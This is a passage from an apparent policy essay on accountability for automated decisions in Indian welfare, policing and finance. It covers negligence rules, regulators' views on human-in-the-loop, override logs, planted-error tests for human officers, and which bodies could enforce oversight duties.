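Htin would therefore replace the vague duty to be careful with specific ones. Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do, and train overseers on the system's failures as well as its normal use. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system in use, and deployers would have to report major failures and near misses to a central database. If a harm remained unexplained, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved otherwise.

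Htin would let a developer rebut the presumption with documents showing that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. This is the weak part of the proposal, because a developer could produce those documents and still have sold software that no officer can oversee. Test results showing how many errors typical users catch would be much better evidence.

Strict liability makes an organisation pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Htin prefers negligence because strict liability could discourage innovation. That worry is reasonable for a small software developer, but it has little force for a pension department, which owed Savitri the money anyway. She should get her arrears, and compensation for the harm she suffered without them, without having to prove that anyone was careless.

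### Accountability without a person in each loop

Some financial regulators doubt that checking individual outputs is the right approach. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. On this view, somebody should be responsible for the whole process, including its design, limits and results.

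Participants in discussions recorded in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, considers it unlikely to be realistic to have a person in the loop for every action an agent takes, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026) reports that in 2024 the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months, and longer tasks mean more steps to approve.

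The FSB still asked for human overseers with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft published in June. It added that institutions and individuals keep "ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. The FSB has since finalised the report, as a notice from the Bank of Japan (2026) shows.

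Regulators are right to hold firms responsible for their trading algorithms, because a firm quickly suffers its own losses and a supervisor can demand its records. The RBI likewise holds lenders responsible for the outcomes of their models. The argument for liability also has some force where harm is irreversible, because an organisation that expects to pay heavily for a death will try to prevent one.

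That only works if the organisation expects to pay. In the pension example, each check prevented an average loss of 3,000 rupees. If only one wronged pensioner in 50 wins compensation, each check saves the department an average of 60 rupees in compensation but costs 100. A department that considered only its own budget would stop checking. It would gain even more than these figures show, because it would also keep the pensions of everyone who doesn't sue.

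The state is also harder to deter than a company, because taxpayers pay the compensation and the officials who chose the software may have moved to other posts. Indian courts have gradually made it easier to sue the state. In Kasturilal v State of Uttar Pradesh (1965), the Supreme Court refused compensation for gold that the police had seized and a constable had stolen, because the police were using sovereign powers. In Nilabati Behera v State of Orissa (1993), it awarded compensation for a death in custody as a breach of the right to life. In Nagendra Rao v State of Andhra Pradesh (1994), it held the state liable because officials had let seized goods spoil.

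Even so, compensation after years in court is no substitute for a 12-minute check. The wrong person could also end up paying the compensation. In Lucknow Development Authority v M.K. Gupta (1993), the Supreme Court told a public authority to compensate a man it had harassed and then recover the money from the officers responsible. In an AI case, a department could use that approach to recover the money from whoever clicked "confirm", unless the court asked who had set the caseload.

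The law can rely mainly on accountability after the event where actions are fast, losses are financial and the deployer is a supervised firm. For arrests and subsistence benefits, it needs both accountability and a prior check.

### Records that can expose a nominal check

Whoever is responsible, a regulator has to be able to find out whether the overseers were doing anything. No single record is enough.

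| Evidence | What a regulator can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether approvals came too fast for anyone to have read the file | A file can stay open while the officer does something else |
| Override rate | Whether an officer never disagrees, or disagrees far more than colleagues | The right rate depends on how often the system is wrong |
| Outcomes of overrides | Whether the officer was right to reject those outputs | It leaves out the errors that the officer accepted |
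| Test cases with known errors | What share of errors the officer catches | The planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Staffing records | Whether the workload was possible at all | People on the roster may have other duties |
| Incident reports | Which faults occurred and how quickly the organisation responded | An empty file may mean that nobody reports anything |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 flagged files, and officers override the software on ten of them, a rate of 1%. In one office, the software made ten mistakes and the officers caught them all. In the other, it made 200, and the officers caught ten and accepted 190. Checking the outcomes of the overrides would not reveal the difference, because all ten were correct in both offices.

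A regulator could tell the two offices apart by investigating some of the files that officers accepted. Home visits to a random 50 of the 990 accepted cases in the poor office would reveal about ten errors, while visits in the good office would reveal none.

A test with planted errors is easier to repeat. The department slips files with known mistakes into the normal workload and counts how many the officers catch. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. With 20 planted errors, the officers in the good office would probably catch nearly all, and those in the poor one about one. Even 20 errors can be informative, because someone who normally catches 30% of errors has only about a 0.5% chance of catching 12 or more.

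The planted cases have to resemble real ones. Haryana restored 44,050 old-age pensions after halting them, and those files could serve as realistic tests if the names and numbers were changed. Some planted files should contain correct flags, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting every flag. The software must remove each test file before it triggers a real payment or cancellation. Officers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. An officer who phones the family or visits the house will discover that the case is invented, so planted files mainly test how well officers read records.

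Test results should count mainly against the deployer. If one officer in 15 does badly, that officer may need training, but if all 15 do, the likely causes are the caseload, the screen or the records they can see. Using the scores to punish individuals would recreate the moral crumple zone, and officers would soon learn to spot the planted files and hurry through the rest.

The FSB's draft supports some of this. In it, the FSB asked firms to track overrides, study the patterns and investigate staff who always approve an agent's recommendations. It also suggested performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. Regulators can also use staffing records, which require no new technology. If two officers approved 24,000 files in 20 working days, they averaged 600 each per day, which is enough to show that the check was nominal.

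### Holding the state to the same rule

Banks already produce records for inspectors, but no inspector visits ration offices to ask about their software. Pattanaik notes that an earlier state government built Samagra Vedika, and argues that the problem is the lack of rules binding governments of any party. An AI law that exempted the state as broadly as the DPDP Act does would not solve that problem.

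A government department can have the same duties as a bank but face different sanctions, such as an order to restore benefits, pay the people it harmed or suspend the system. An official could object that the Constitution already binds government more tightly than business, and that fining a department only moves public money from one account to another. The point about fines is a good one, but it affects only the choice of sanction, not whether the department should have the duty.

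The limits on Parliament's power over state governments are a more serious difficulty. The Constitution lets the states legislate on police, public order and hospitals, and Parliament on banking, insurance and stock exchanges. Both can legislate on social security and criminal procedure, and Parliament's law generally prevails if the two conflict. Parliament can also legislate on subjects the Constitution does not list, and AI might be one of them.

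When someone challenges a law on these grounds, courts ask what the law is mainly about. The Right to Information Act, 2005 (RTI Act) already binds state departments, so a general law on automated decisions could probably bind them too, even if it incidentally affected hospitals or the police. A law prescribing how many state police officers must examine a face match would be easier to attack as a law about policing. Parliament could avoid this problem by amending the code of criminal procedure, where its power is clear, to ban arrests based only on a face match.

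Purchase contracts can reach further than legislation in some respects. The FSB wants financial firms' contracts with AI suppliers to include rights of access, audit and information, and firms to ask before buying whether the product allows meaningful oversight. A state department needs the same terms, because it can't show an auditor the override logs if the vendor owns them. The central government has the leverage to impose such terms on states, since it pays for most of the subsidised grain they distribute. But a pensioner can't enforce the contract because she isn't a party to it, and a contract doesn't cover software that a department writes itself.

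Outsiders have relied on the RTI Act to expose nominal approval, including the 43 approvals given in one day in the Delhi tax case. Since November 2025, however, an amendment made by the DPDP Act has let public bodies refuse requests for any personal information. Previously they could refuse only if the information had no relationship to public activity or its release would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and even then the public interest could override the refusal. Applicants must now rely on a separate clause that still allows disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm.

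A department should still have to release totals, such as the number of flags an office confirmed in a month. It might now refuse to say how many one named officer confirmed, which was the figure that mattered in Delhi. The RTI Act also generally gives access only to existing records, so if nobody logged the time spent on each file, an applicant cannot get that information. A duty to keep the logs and publish the totals for each office would avoid most of these disputes without exposing any pensioner's data.

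### Who would demand the records

Several Indian bodies could enforce parts of an oversight duty, with very different powers.

| Body | Power to demand records | Power to order changes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBI, SEBI and IRDAI | Yes, from firms they supervise | Yes | No role in welfare or policing |
| CAG, the national auditor | Yes, from central and state offices | No; it reports to legislatures | Its audits often come years later |
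| Information commissions | Yes, on an appeal or complaint | Only on access and record-keeping | They don't judge whether a decision was sound |
| Data Protection Board | Yes, in an inquiry | Yes, on personal data | It has no members yet |
| AI Safety Institute | None under statute | None | It depends on cooperation |
| AI Governance Group | None under statute | None | Its role is to coordinate policy |

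The national AI Governance Guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries, and assigned research, testing and advice on standards to the AI Safety Institute. Pattanaik credits the institute with giving the government technical ability it lacked two years ago. The institute could design realistic test files and help regulators interpret the results. But it can't make a state department run the tests, and because it is part of the government's own AI programme, it would be a poor judge of the government's systems.

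For banks, brokers and insurers, existing regulators are a better choice than a new AI regulator. They have inspectors, know the business, and can penalise a firm that refuses to hand over its records. A new regulator would need years to build the same knowledge, and the empty Data Protection Board shows how long India can take to appoint people. However, the RBI and IRDAI might accept different evidence for the same kind of check. Shared test methods from the institute would reduce that inconsistency.

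Welfare and policing have no such regulator, so somebody needs new powers there. A single national body would have to inspect thousands of offices, and states would resist its authority over their police. Another possible model is the information commissions, since one Act of Parliament created a central commission for central bodies and a separate one in each state. State oversight commissions could demand logs, order tests and suspend a system that failed them. They would need secure budgets and a deadline for filling vacancies, since several information commissions have had empty seats and long backlogs. Until such bodies exist, the CAG could request override logs and staffing records in its ordinary audits of pensions and rations without a new law.
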